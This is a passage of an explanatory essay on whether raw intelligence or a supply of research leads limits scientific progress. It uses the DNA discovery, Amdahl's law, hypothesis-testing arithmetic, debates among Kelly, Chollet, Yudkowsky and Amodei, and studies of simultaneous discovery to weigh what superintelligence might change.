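# Does intelligence or a supply of research leads limit scientific progress, and what would superintelligence change?

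## What it means for something to limit scientific progress

Scientific discoveries depend on the ability of researchers, their instruments and data, and the promising directions open to them. Economists who study growth have long asked which of these holds science back. The question has become more pressing now that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. Some people expect superintelligence to speed up science enormously. Others reply that it would add little if it had nothing promising to pursue or no way to test its ideas.

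Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a mind far more intelligent than any human would not solve every scientific problem within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. The effect on a given field could fall anywhere between these extremes, and estimating it requires looking at each of the field's inputs separately.

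### The inputs in one project

The search for the structure of DNA, which ended in 1953, contains a fairly clear example of each input.

A *lead* is a specific research direction that existing evidence or theory gives some reason to think will succeed if pursued. In the 1930s, DNA was hardly a lead. *A Speculative History of DNA* (Cobb, 2016) recounts that biologists believed genes consisted of protein, and that DNA looked dull because it had only four chemical bases, probably in equal amounts. Then in 1944 the microbiologist Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA was the substance that turned harmless pneumococcus bacteria virulent. This made the structure of DNA worth investigating, since genes might consist of DNA too. Competent people can disagree about how strong a lead is. Many biologists stayed doubtful about DNA, and as late as 1961 an article in *Nature* allowed that genes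 might be protein.

The tools and data came largely from X-ray diffraction, in which researchers work out the shape of a molecule from the pattern X-rays make after passing through it. In 1950 Maurice Wilkins, at King's College London, received carefully prepared calf DNA from a Swiss chemist that gave much sharper patterns than earlier samples, according to *The DNA Story, Part III* (Doty, 2004). Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took an especially clear picture in the first half of 1952. Chemistry contributed Erwin Chargaff's finding that two of the bases, adenine and thymine, always occur in equal amounts, as do the other two.

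*Raw intelligence* is the ability to reason, solve problems and learn, considered apart from the information, instruments and time available. The nearest thing to a pure case of its effect came in February 1953, when Francis Crick, in Cambridge, read a report from the King's group that included Franklin's finding that one form of DNA had a particular crystal symmetry. Crick saw immediately that the molecule's chains must run in opposite directions. Franklin and Wilkins had the same finding but missed this implication. Crick recognised the pattern from earlier work on proteins, however, so part of what looks like intelligence was information. Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort still argue, from newly found documents, that Franklin was an equal contributor, as the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) reports.

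A laboratory can buy a microscope or hire a chemist, but leads mostly come from earlier research. Avery's lead took nearly a decade of experiments, and following it up produced the double helix. Near the end of *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), James Watson and Crick provided the next lead when they remarked that the pairing of the bases "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". The Exploratorium, a science museum, traces genetic engineering and the decoding of the human genome back to that lead in *It has not escaped our notice*.

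Research both uses leads and produces them, which makes it hard to tell whether intelligence or the supply of leads limits progress. If leads are scarce and intelligence can't make them arrive faster, extra intelligence goes unused, but if intelligence helps produce leads, more of it may partly relieve the shortage.

### Binding constraints, complements and substitutes

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. A *binding constraint* is the input whose increase would raise output most, while more of the other inputs would raise it little. In development economics, *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2008) advises reformers to identify the binding constraint in their own country before they use scarce political capital on it.

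Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has ten planes and fifteen pilots, and each plane takes one pilot, then another plane would add a flight but another pilot would not, so the shortage of planes is the limit. If the air force bought five more planes, every pilot would have one, and a sixteenth plane would add no flights without another pilot.

Planes and pilots are *complements* because more of one makes the other more useful, but can't make up for a shortage of it. *Substitutes* can replace each other. For example, a laboratory that needs its images sorted can hire an assistant or install software. Most real pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is zero when inputs work only in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots, and rises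 as replacement gets easier.

Finding where a real pair of inputs falls on that scale is difficult. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it for AI research, where the inputs are researchers' thinking and the computing power that runs their experiments. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, which implies that clever AI could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. When a second model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero, which implies that the AI would soon be limited by how many experiments it could run.

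### Five months of thinking, five months of experiments

Suppose a project needs five months of thinking and then five months of experiments. A researcher who thinks infinitely fast would still have to wait five months for the experiments, so faster thinking can at most halve the project's length. A researcher who thinks only ten times as fast would get most of that gain, finishing in five and a half months.

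Other proportions give very different answers:

| Thinking | Experiments | Total if thinking is 10 times as fast | Total if thinking is instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 9.1 months | 9 months | 1.1 times |
| 5 months | 5 months | 5.5 months | 5 months | 2 times |
| 9 months | 1 month | 1.9 months | 1 month | 10 times |
| 9.9 months | 0.1 months | 1.09 months | 0.1 months | 100 times |

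In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The speed-up never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* gets. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to science as a whole. It supposes that 90% of scientific labour is routine execution, which AI can accelerate, and that 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time. This limits the speed-up to tenfold, and the paper offers this as the explanation for Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in five to ten years. However, a tenfold speed-up only accounts for the ten-year end of that forecast, since fitting a century into five years would take a twentyfold speed-up. The paper treats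 thinking as the slow part and laboratory work as the part that speeds up. The arithmetic would be the same if these were reversed, so finding out which part stays slow requires observation.

The five-months example also rests on two assumptions that may well fail. One is that experiments will take as long as they do now. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divide biomedical research into eight cognitive tasks and one physical task, running the experiments. From published reports of speed-ups, they conclude that future AI could make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical ones up to 25 times faster. At those rates, the ten-month project would take about a week, a fortyfold gain. But they also warn that some biological steps cannot be sped up, and the eight senior researchers they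 consulted doubted that experiments would become so much faster. If one of the five experimental months is spent waiting for cells to grow, the project takes about 1.2 months and the gain drops from fortyfold to eightfold.

The other assumption is that intelligence only makes thinking faster. A better thinker might also need fewer experiments, and cutting them from five months to one would raise the limit on the speedup from two to ten. Amodei expects gains of this kind, for instance from new methods that let biologists learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. In the DNA project, the X-ray pictures of fibres held far too little information to locate every atom, as Doty explains, and Watson and Crick made up much of the difference by building models from known bond lengths and angles. Such reasoning cannot always replace data. In Amodei's example, particle physicists already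 have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

### The simplest formula for progress

An *idea production function* is a formula that gives the rate of new discoveries from the research inputs and from existing knowledge. The simplest one in common use is

progress = effort^λ × knowledge^(1 − β)

or, in symbols, Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1 − β). Here A is the stock of knowledge, Ȧ is the amount added to it per year, and R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

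The exponent λ describes duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually set it lower, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's work and new recruits may be less able than existing ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, so a hundred times the effort yields only about thirty times the progress. It adds that λ might be closer to 1 for AI researchers, since the hundredth copy of a system is as able as the first.

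The exponent 1 − β describes what past discoveries do to the next ones. They can help, by supplying leads and tools, and they can hinder, because researchers tend to find the easy things first. The formula records only the balance of the two:

- If β is 0, twice the knowledge means twice the progress, and a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year.
- If β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps, but by less than that, and percentage growth slows unless effort keeps rising.
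- If β is 1, the amount already discovered makes no difference to how much a given effort adds.
- If β is above 1, each discovery makes the next one harder even in absolute terms.

Charles Jones (2021) finds in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the evidence favours a β above 0, though the size of β varies greatly between the cases economists have measured.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In the formula, λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, so when λ is 0.75, 1% more effort produces about 0.75% more progress.

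The formula's main weakness for this question is that it keeps that elasticity constant however much effort increases. In the five-months project, the elasticity equals the share of the project's time spent thinking, so it falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.09 once thinking is ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that research needs physical experiments as well as thought, so adding more AI thinking becomes less and less useful. The formula also has no separate term for intelligence. It counts a researcher who does the work of a thousand people as a thousand people, which leaves out any idea that a thousand ordinary researchers would never have had.

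### Different fields, and a constraint that moves

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, expects the effect of superintelligence to differ sharply between fields. Thinking makes up nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, so superintelligence could multiply progress enormously there. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so the gain may be modest.

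When one constraint in a field is relaxed, another can also take its place. Benjamin Jones gives an example from economics, where a computer can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand. Economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast, because other parts of the work now hold it back. Amodei thinks other inputs would also hold a superintelligent system back heavily at first, but that over the years it would find ways around many of them, for instance by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator.

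The constraint on the DNA project changed several times in under ten years. Before 1944 biologists had little reason to care about the molecule, and until 1950 the King's group lacked good enough samples. By July 1952 Franklin and Gosling had their X-ray picture, but Franklin put it aside. She and Wilkins were working in isolation from each other, and the heads of the King's and Cambridge laboratories had agreed that Cambridge should stop working on DNA. During those months a sharper camera would have changed little, and a cleverer crystallographer probably wouldn't have changed much either. The project lacked cooperation, which none of the formulas include. Crick received the King's report in mid-February 1953, after the ban on Cambridge's DNA work had been lifted, and the model was built by 7 March.

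## The argument that a brilliant thinker without leads adds little

People who doubt that superintelligence would transform science often rely on an argument with four steps:

1. Discoveries require information about the world that thinking alone can't supply.
2. The information people already have supports only a limited number of promising directions.
3. Greater intelligence does not create many more of those directions.
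4. Once competent people are pursuing the available leads, extra intelligence therefore adds little.

Most of the dispute is over whether intelligence can create leads, since nearly everyone accepts that discoveries take some information.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, asks what happens the next day, and answers "not much". He was responding to a scenario in which the AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has self-assembling nanotechnology two days later.

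Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because there isn't enough data. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years. Simulating a cell wouldn't avoid the wait entirely, because researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

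Kelly still expects a superhuman AI to accelerate science and even ask questions that no human would ask. Asking new questions is one way of finding leads, so his essay gives much stronger support to the claim that discovery needs data than to the claim that intelligence can't supply directions. He also gives no evidence that the existing data on ageing are insufficient. Such evidence would be hard to get, since nobody knows what a perfect reader would find in those data.

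François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, puts more weight on a thinker's surroundings. His essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) is about whether an AI could rapidly and repeatedly make itself smarter, but much of it applies to science too. He points out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing, a small vocabulary and few intellectual challenges. He thinks surroundings still hold people back more than brains do, and adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve major unsolved problems in proportion to their gifts. In an AI Podcast interview titled *François Chollet*, he accepted that any problem-solving process can be sped up, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

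Other sceptics point out that far more people can become scientists now than in the early twentieth century, yet physics hasn't sped up to match. But the remaining discoveries may be harder, so this doesn't show that intelligence has stopped helping.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also rule out human achievements. He argues that the smartest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets doesn't show that no human can walk on the Moon.

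Chollet compares the same human brain in different surroundings, while Yudkowsky compares different brains on the same planet. The difference is enormous in both cases, as one would expect if intelligence and accumulated knowledge are complements. But neither comparison shows how much a better brain would add in a modern laboratory, which is what matters here.

Yudkowsky also rejects using high-IQ people to infer what a superintelligence could do. Even the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly the same size and design as everyone else's, so his achievements are weak evidence of what a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster could do. No human could have reinvented strategy for the board game Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself.

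Go is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules are completely known, so the program could test any idea by playing another game inside the computer. A biologist can't learn what a new drug does to the liver that way. Yudkowsky doubts that the difference is so sharp, since human civilisation also taught itself without outside help. But civilisation learned partly through physical experiments, which can't run faster than the processes they study.

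### How much the evidence already contains

Yudkowsky argues that people get far less out of their evidence than it contains. He gives the example of a coin that comes up heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. A statistical rule that only counts the results will settle on a one-in-three chance of heads for every throw. A person who spots the pattern can soon predict each throw with near-certainty from the same data. A still better reasoner might find patterns that people miss.

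His short story *That Alien Message* (2008), on the site Read the Sequences, applies this idea to physics. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit per second, and transmit a picture over about a month and a half. Another picture arrives every ten years. After a few pictures, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five spatial dimensions. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently.

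The story can't count as evidence for this, because Yudkowsky chose how much the pictures would reveal. It also contains limits of the kind Kelly describes. After the first picture, physicists have two rival theories, and they need the second picture to eliminate one. After the third, they have to make major revisions to the surviving theory. They needed these further observations even though their world was full of Einsteins and they had ten years to think about each picture.

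Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. For an apple falling near the ground, relativistic corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect, so the video couldn't favour Einstein's theory over Newton's. But Yudkowsky says only that the machine would be considering the theory, perhaps ranked below Newton's. It could do that by listing possible laws of physics from the simplest upwards and keeping those that fit the frames, but it would still need other evidence to choose between them.

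In his essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates how much evidence it takes to arrive at a correct theory. He measures evidence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one hypothesis out of a hundred million takes about 27 bits. A test that a false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing supplies about 20 bits, which would still leave around a hundred false hypotheses.

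Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out general relativity when he first thought of its equations, years before the 1919 eclipse observations tested the theory. Even a hunch needs evidence, because a brain without enough of it could only be right by luck.

A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* at the forum LessWrong argued that Einstein may well have been lucky. Most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have been the one whose guess happened to succeed. To judge his method fairly, we would also have to count the confident theorists who failed.

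If Yudkowsky is right, researchers can often find a lead by noticing what existing observations imply. In his reply to Chollet, he also considers that opportunities may come in sequence, with each advance opening up the next, and asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through that sequence much faster. Whether it could depends on how many of the steps need new experiments. In the work on DNA, Crick saw at once what the crystal symmetry implied, but Avery's group needed years of work with bacteria to show that DNA was worth studying.

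Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) looks for evidence about the returns to intelligence in human evolution. As the MIRI reply summarises the argument, brains grew over the last few million years of human ancestry. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour growth only when the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. He infers that the marginal returns to brain size were increasing over this period, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. But these returns took the form of surviving offspring, and hunting and child-rearing don't require experimental equipment such as a particle collider, so they are weak evidence about the returns to intelligence in modern physics.

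### Ten experiments and 1,024 hypotheses

Suppose a researcher has 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and can only run experiments with two possible results. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, finding the true hypothesis takes ten bits of information, and each experiment supplies at most one.

A perfect reasoner designs each experiment so that half the remaining hypotheses predict a yes and the other half a no. The first result leaves 512 hypotheses, the next leaves 256, and after ten experiments only the true one remains. A poor reasoner who tests the hypotheses one by one will need about 512 experiments on average. Most researchers would presumably do better than that without being perfect:

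| What each experiment separates from the rest | Information per experiment | Experiments needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| A single hypothesis | 0.01 bits at first | about 512 |
| A tenth of the remaining hypotheses | 0.47 bits | about 21 |
| A quarter of the remaining hypotheses | 0.81 bits | about 12 |
| Half of the remaining hypotheses | 1 bit | 10 |

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments to ten but no further, unless existing data already contain some of the answer. Testing a tenth of the hypotheses at a time, instead of one, makes research about 24 times as efficient. Going from there to the minimum of ten experiments only doubles the efficiency. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the sceptics depends on how far today's scientists are from the minimum. If they typically need twice the minimum number of experiments, superintelligence can't eliminate many, but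 if they need fifty times the minimum, it could eliminate nearly all of them.

Chollet has since made a similar point in an online post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell considers this mostly wrong, though he agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height. The comparison doesn't establish how close intelligence is now to the point where further gains hardly matter.

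The minimum number of experiments can also fall. If old records, read properly, rule out all but 32 hypotheses, five experiments are enough. If they rule out all but one, the perfect reasoner needs no experiments and will find a lead in records that everyone else thinks have nothing more to offer.

The number of experiments needed also depends on the instruments. An experiment with 32 equally likely results supplies five bits, so two of them could supply as much information as ten yes-or-no experiments. But if an unreliable instrument gives the wrong answer one time in ten, a yes-or-no experiment supplies at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number needed rises from ten to about 19. A clever researcher might design a better instrument, but someone would still have to build it.

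Even when a problem requires a minimum number of experiments, a researcher can sometimes save time by running them at once. The researcher could number the hypotheses in binary, with ten digits each, and run ten experiments at the same time, one to determine each digit. This would cost as much as running them in sequence but take a tenth of the time. But it only works if suitable experiments exist and can be designed in advance, and often a scientist can't tell what to try next until the last result is in.

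The example assumes that the true hypothesis is already on the list, but thinking of that hypothesis is an important part of finding leads. If nobody has thought of it, eliminating the other 1,023 will at best show that something is missing. Extra intelligence could help find the missing hypothesis, even in a field that chooses its experiments almost perfectly.

### Why mathematics has no such floor

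A mathematical proof derives its conclusion from axioms, the statements that mathematicians start from. A mathematician who knows the axioms already has all the information that a proof requires, so no experiments are needed. AI needed no laboratory data when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, a result that Zhang Jiaxin reports in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?").

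Thinking can still require a lot of computation. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, emphasises a problem he calls computational irreducibility. Even when researchers know all the rules of a system, they may have to follow them step by step to find out what it will do. A superintelligent mathematician could therefore run out of computing time or waste it on a bad direction. But it could also generate its own leads by working through examples and looking for patterns, without waiting for laboratory supplies.

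The same is true of any scientific question that can be answered by calculating from known laws. In principle, much of chemistry follows from quantum mechanics, though exact calculations for large molecules usually take too long. Kelly's argument is therefore weak in mathematics and much stronger in biology, where researchers often don't know which mechanisms are involved.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

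Between these positions, Amodei proposes to ask of each task how much being smarter helps, and over what period. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, and he lists five factors that limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, machines take time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Where data are missing, better reasoning may not make up for them.
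- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what researchers can do, as with the rules on clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

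In the example of the 1,024 hypotheses, missing data determine how many bits the researcher still needs, and the speed of the outside world determines how long each experiment takes. Complexity can limit forecasts even after the researcher has found the true hypothesis. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

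Amodei nevertheless thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long random searches. The successful projects also tended to be small, and few people thought they were promising, which he takes as a sign that ingenuity mattered more than money. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

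These are the impressions of someone who has worked as a biologist and now runs an AI company. They don't rule out other explanations. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may have better equipment or hear about good leads sooner.

Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of it in one. Although a thousand years in ten is the same average rate as a hundred in one, ten years leave time for many rounds of experiments, each building on the last, while a single year may leave time for only a few. AI could run a great many projects at once, but it would still have to wait for each one's results.

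One reader, in a LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around these bottlenecks. Amodei expects AI to get around many of them eventually, so the two mainly disagree about how long that would take. The list of bottlenecks gives no estimate of how quickly each would loosen, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

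### Could an AI have discovered general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a machine can find a major lead by itself. He would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily, February 2026). He would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since narrowed his forecast to two to three years. In another interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he said he wants AI to invent its own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones.

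In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect today's language models to fail. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to reach general relativity by induction, and couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction has to start from them. A language model might well derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them, but Zahavy thinks it couldn't come up with them. He suggests that models able to simulate the physical world might do better.

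Zhang says early attempts at similar tests have mostly failed. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on data from before 1900, then described physical phenomena to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly imitated the language of old physics texts. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop this further.

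Another group, led by the computer scientist Nick Levine, found that a model supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge can leak in because some historical documents are misdated and digitisation introduces further errors. A successful result would therefore need careful checking.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated planets. They gave an orbital-mechanics model many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to test whether it would infer the law of gravity. According to Zhang, the model learned something from the data but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. It had plenty of data, so a shortage of evidence can't explain the failure.

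If an AI failed Hassabis's test, that would likewise point to a limit in the AI more than to a lack of evidence. Einstein completed general relativity without any decisive new experiment after 1911, and the main anomaly it explained, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, had puzzled astronomers since the 1850s. The AI might be unable to form the right hypothesis, or it might be a weaker model because far less text survives from before 1911 than is available today. Neither explanation would show that a superintelligence would also fail.

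If an AI trained on everything up to 1911 produced general relativity, that would be good evidence against the claim that intelligence can't create leads. How good would depend on how many theories the AI offered and on the cut-off date. If it offered 1,024 theories, including general relativity, someone else would have to supply the ten bits of information needed to pick out the right one. Einstein proposed in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and this idea led to general relativity. That AI would start with Einstein's lead, so a 1906 cut-off would be a much better test of whether it could find one.

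Even success wouldn't show that an AI could solve ageing or fusion by thinking about existing data. Einstein had already shown that there was enough evidence to work out general relativity, but nobody knows whether there is enough to solve those problems.

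## Whether discoveries wait for evidence or for someone to notice

We can use past discoveries to check how often the evidence is already there, as it was for general relativity. For each one, we can measure the delay between when everything it needed first became available and when it was made. If most discoveries come almost at once, researchers are using up leads as fast as they appear, and only a faster supply of leads would help much. If most come decades late, leads went unused because nobody noticed them or nobody could follow them up.

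Nobody records when a discovery becomes possible, so researchers rely on indirect signs. If two people make the same discovery at about the same time, the groundwork may only just have been finished. A published finding that goes unused for decades may have been a lead that nobody noticed.

### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

In 1846 two astronomers independently predicted Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Sociologists call such a case a *multiple*. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples in 1922, which they collected from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

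Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in his 1961 paper "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", for which he collected 264 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He thought most discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others too if the first discoverer hadn't announced the result. Brooke explains that Merton's evidence for this included scientists' anxiety about being first, which suggests that they expect rivals to be close behind.

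Scientists' fear of being scooped is a poor guide to the actual risk. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%.

The management researcher Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge that critics also attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have claims to the light bulb, for example, but whether they invented the same thing depends on how broadly one defines the invention.

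### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Simonton reworked Ogburn and Thomas's list of discoveries that more than one person made independently. Kelly (2010), who coined "thinkism", uses Simonton's results to argue that inventors are interchangeable and inventions inevitable. But Simonton objected that chance alone would produce many such cases, even if no discovery were inevitable.

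Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach and that researchers succeed 1,000 times, each time hitting one of the discoveries at random without knowing what the others have found. Some discoveries will get two or three hits and others will get none. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared this pattern with Merton's cases in the 1960s:

| Independent discoverers | Expected by chance | Merton's cases |
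|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close except in the last row, so if researchers picked discoveries at random, we would expect a list roughly like Merton's. In this model, nobody makes 368 of the discoveries even though they were all within reach, which would be a large stock of unused leads.

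However, the match doesn't show that the stock exists. Lists of multiples leave out discoveries that only one person made, and nobody can list the ones that no one has made, so the two largest rows are guesswork. Historians may also be more likely to notice a famous discovery with five claimants than an obscure one with two. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also noted that the records show who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed.

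### How often researchers duplicate one another

To find out how common multiples are, researchers need a field where they can see nearly all projects, duplicated or not. Hill and Stein found one in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the database usually keeps it secret for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure before either becomes public, they almost certainly reached it independently. Hill and Stein counted 1,611 such races in the data for 1999 to 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

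In *Idea Twins*, Bikard used citation patterns to search for twins across biomedicine. If many authors cite the same two papers side by side in one set of brackets, the two probably report the same finding. The search found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database that held about 29 million biomedical papers. The paired papers had similar texts, and journals had often printed them back to back. But the method can only detect papers with enough citations, so dividing the number of pairs by the size of the database would understate how common twins are.

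In *How common is independent discovery*, the economist Matt Clancy compares several such studies and estimates that 2–3% of academic papers describe a discovery that another paper made independently. The figure is far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents it granted on applications from roughly that period.

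Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher abandoned a project. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of completing it in any given year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. By this estimate, most ordinary discoveries would go unmade for at least 20 years if the original researcher gave up. The calculation probably underestimates how many researchers work on the same problem, since many drop a project when a rival publishes, and their unfinished work is never counted as a duplicate.

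More teams worked on proteins that looked likely to attract many citations, and the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If that raises the yearly chance of duplication to 10%, the chance that a discovery waits more than 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that leads that look important in advance rarely wait long, while discoveries whose importance only becomes clear afterwards could wait a very long time. Amodei's impression is that few people expected much from biology's most successful projects. If he is right, many of them were discoveries of the second kind.

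Even when two people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the ideas and evidence behind it aren't necessarily new. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced natural selection together in 1858, and both credited an essay on population that Thomas Malthus had published 60 years earlier. They also drew on the animals and plants they had seen on long voyages, so it is hard to say when the theory first became possible.

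Mathematics is a cleaner test because it needs no experiments. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. If discoveries came as soon as the groundwork existed, both sides should have found much the same things. Clancy recounts that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and no American he asked could help. After the Iron Curtain fell, he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The Soviet Union had built a school around Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did much less in the subfields where the Soviets were strong. So at least some leads in mathematics went unused in America for decades because too few people there had the right interests and training. But Clancy cautions that the output and citations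 of American mathematics changed little once the two sides could talk freely, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the border or because both sides had found them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Some leads are already published, but they are split between papers that no one person reads. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known example is about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes tighten until blood stops flowing.

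Swanson had no laboratory and wasn't a physician. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how he compared the titles of papers on Raynaud's syndrome with those of papers on fish oil by hand, looking for shared terms. In the papers on Raynaud's, patients tended to have unusually thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped together too readily. In the papers on fish oil, one of its fatty acids, EPA, made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

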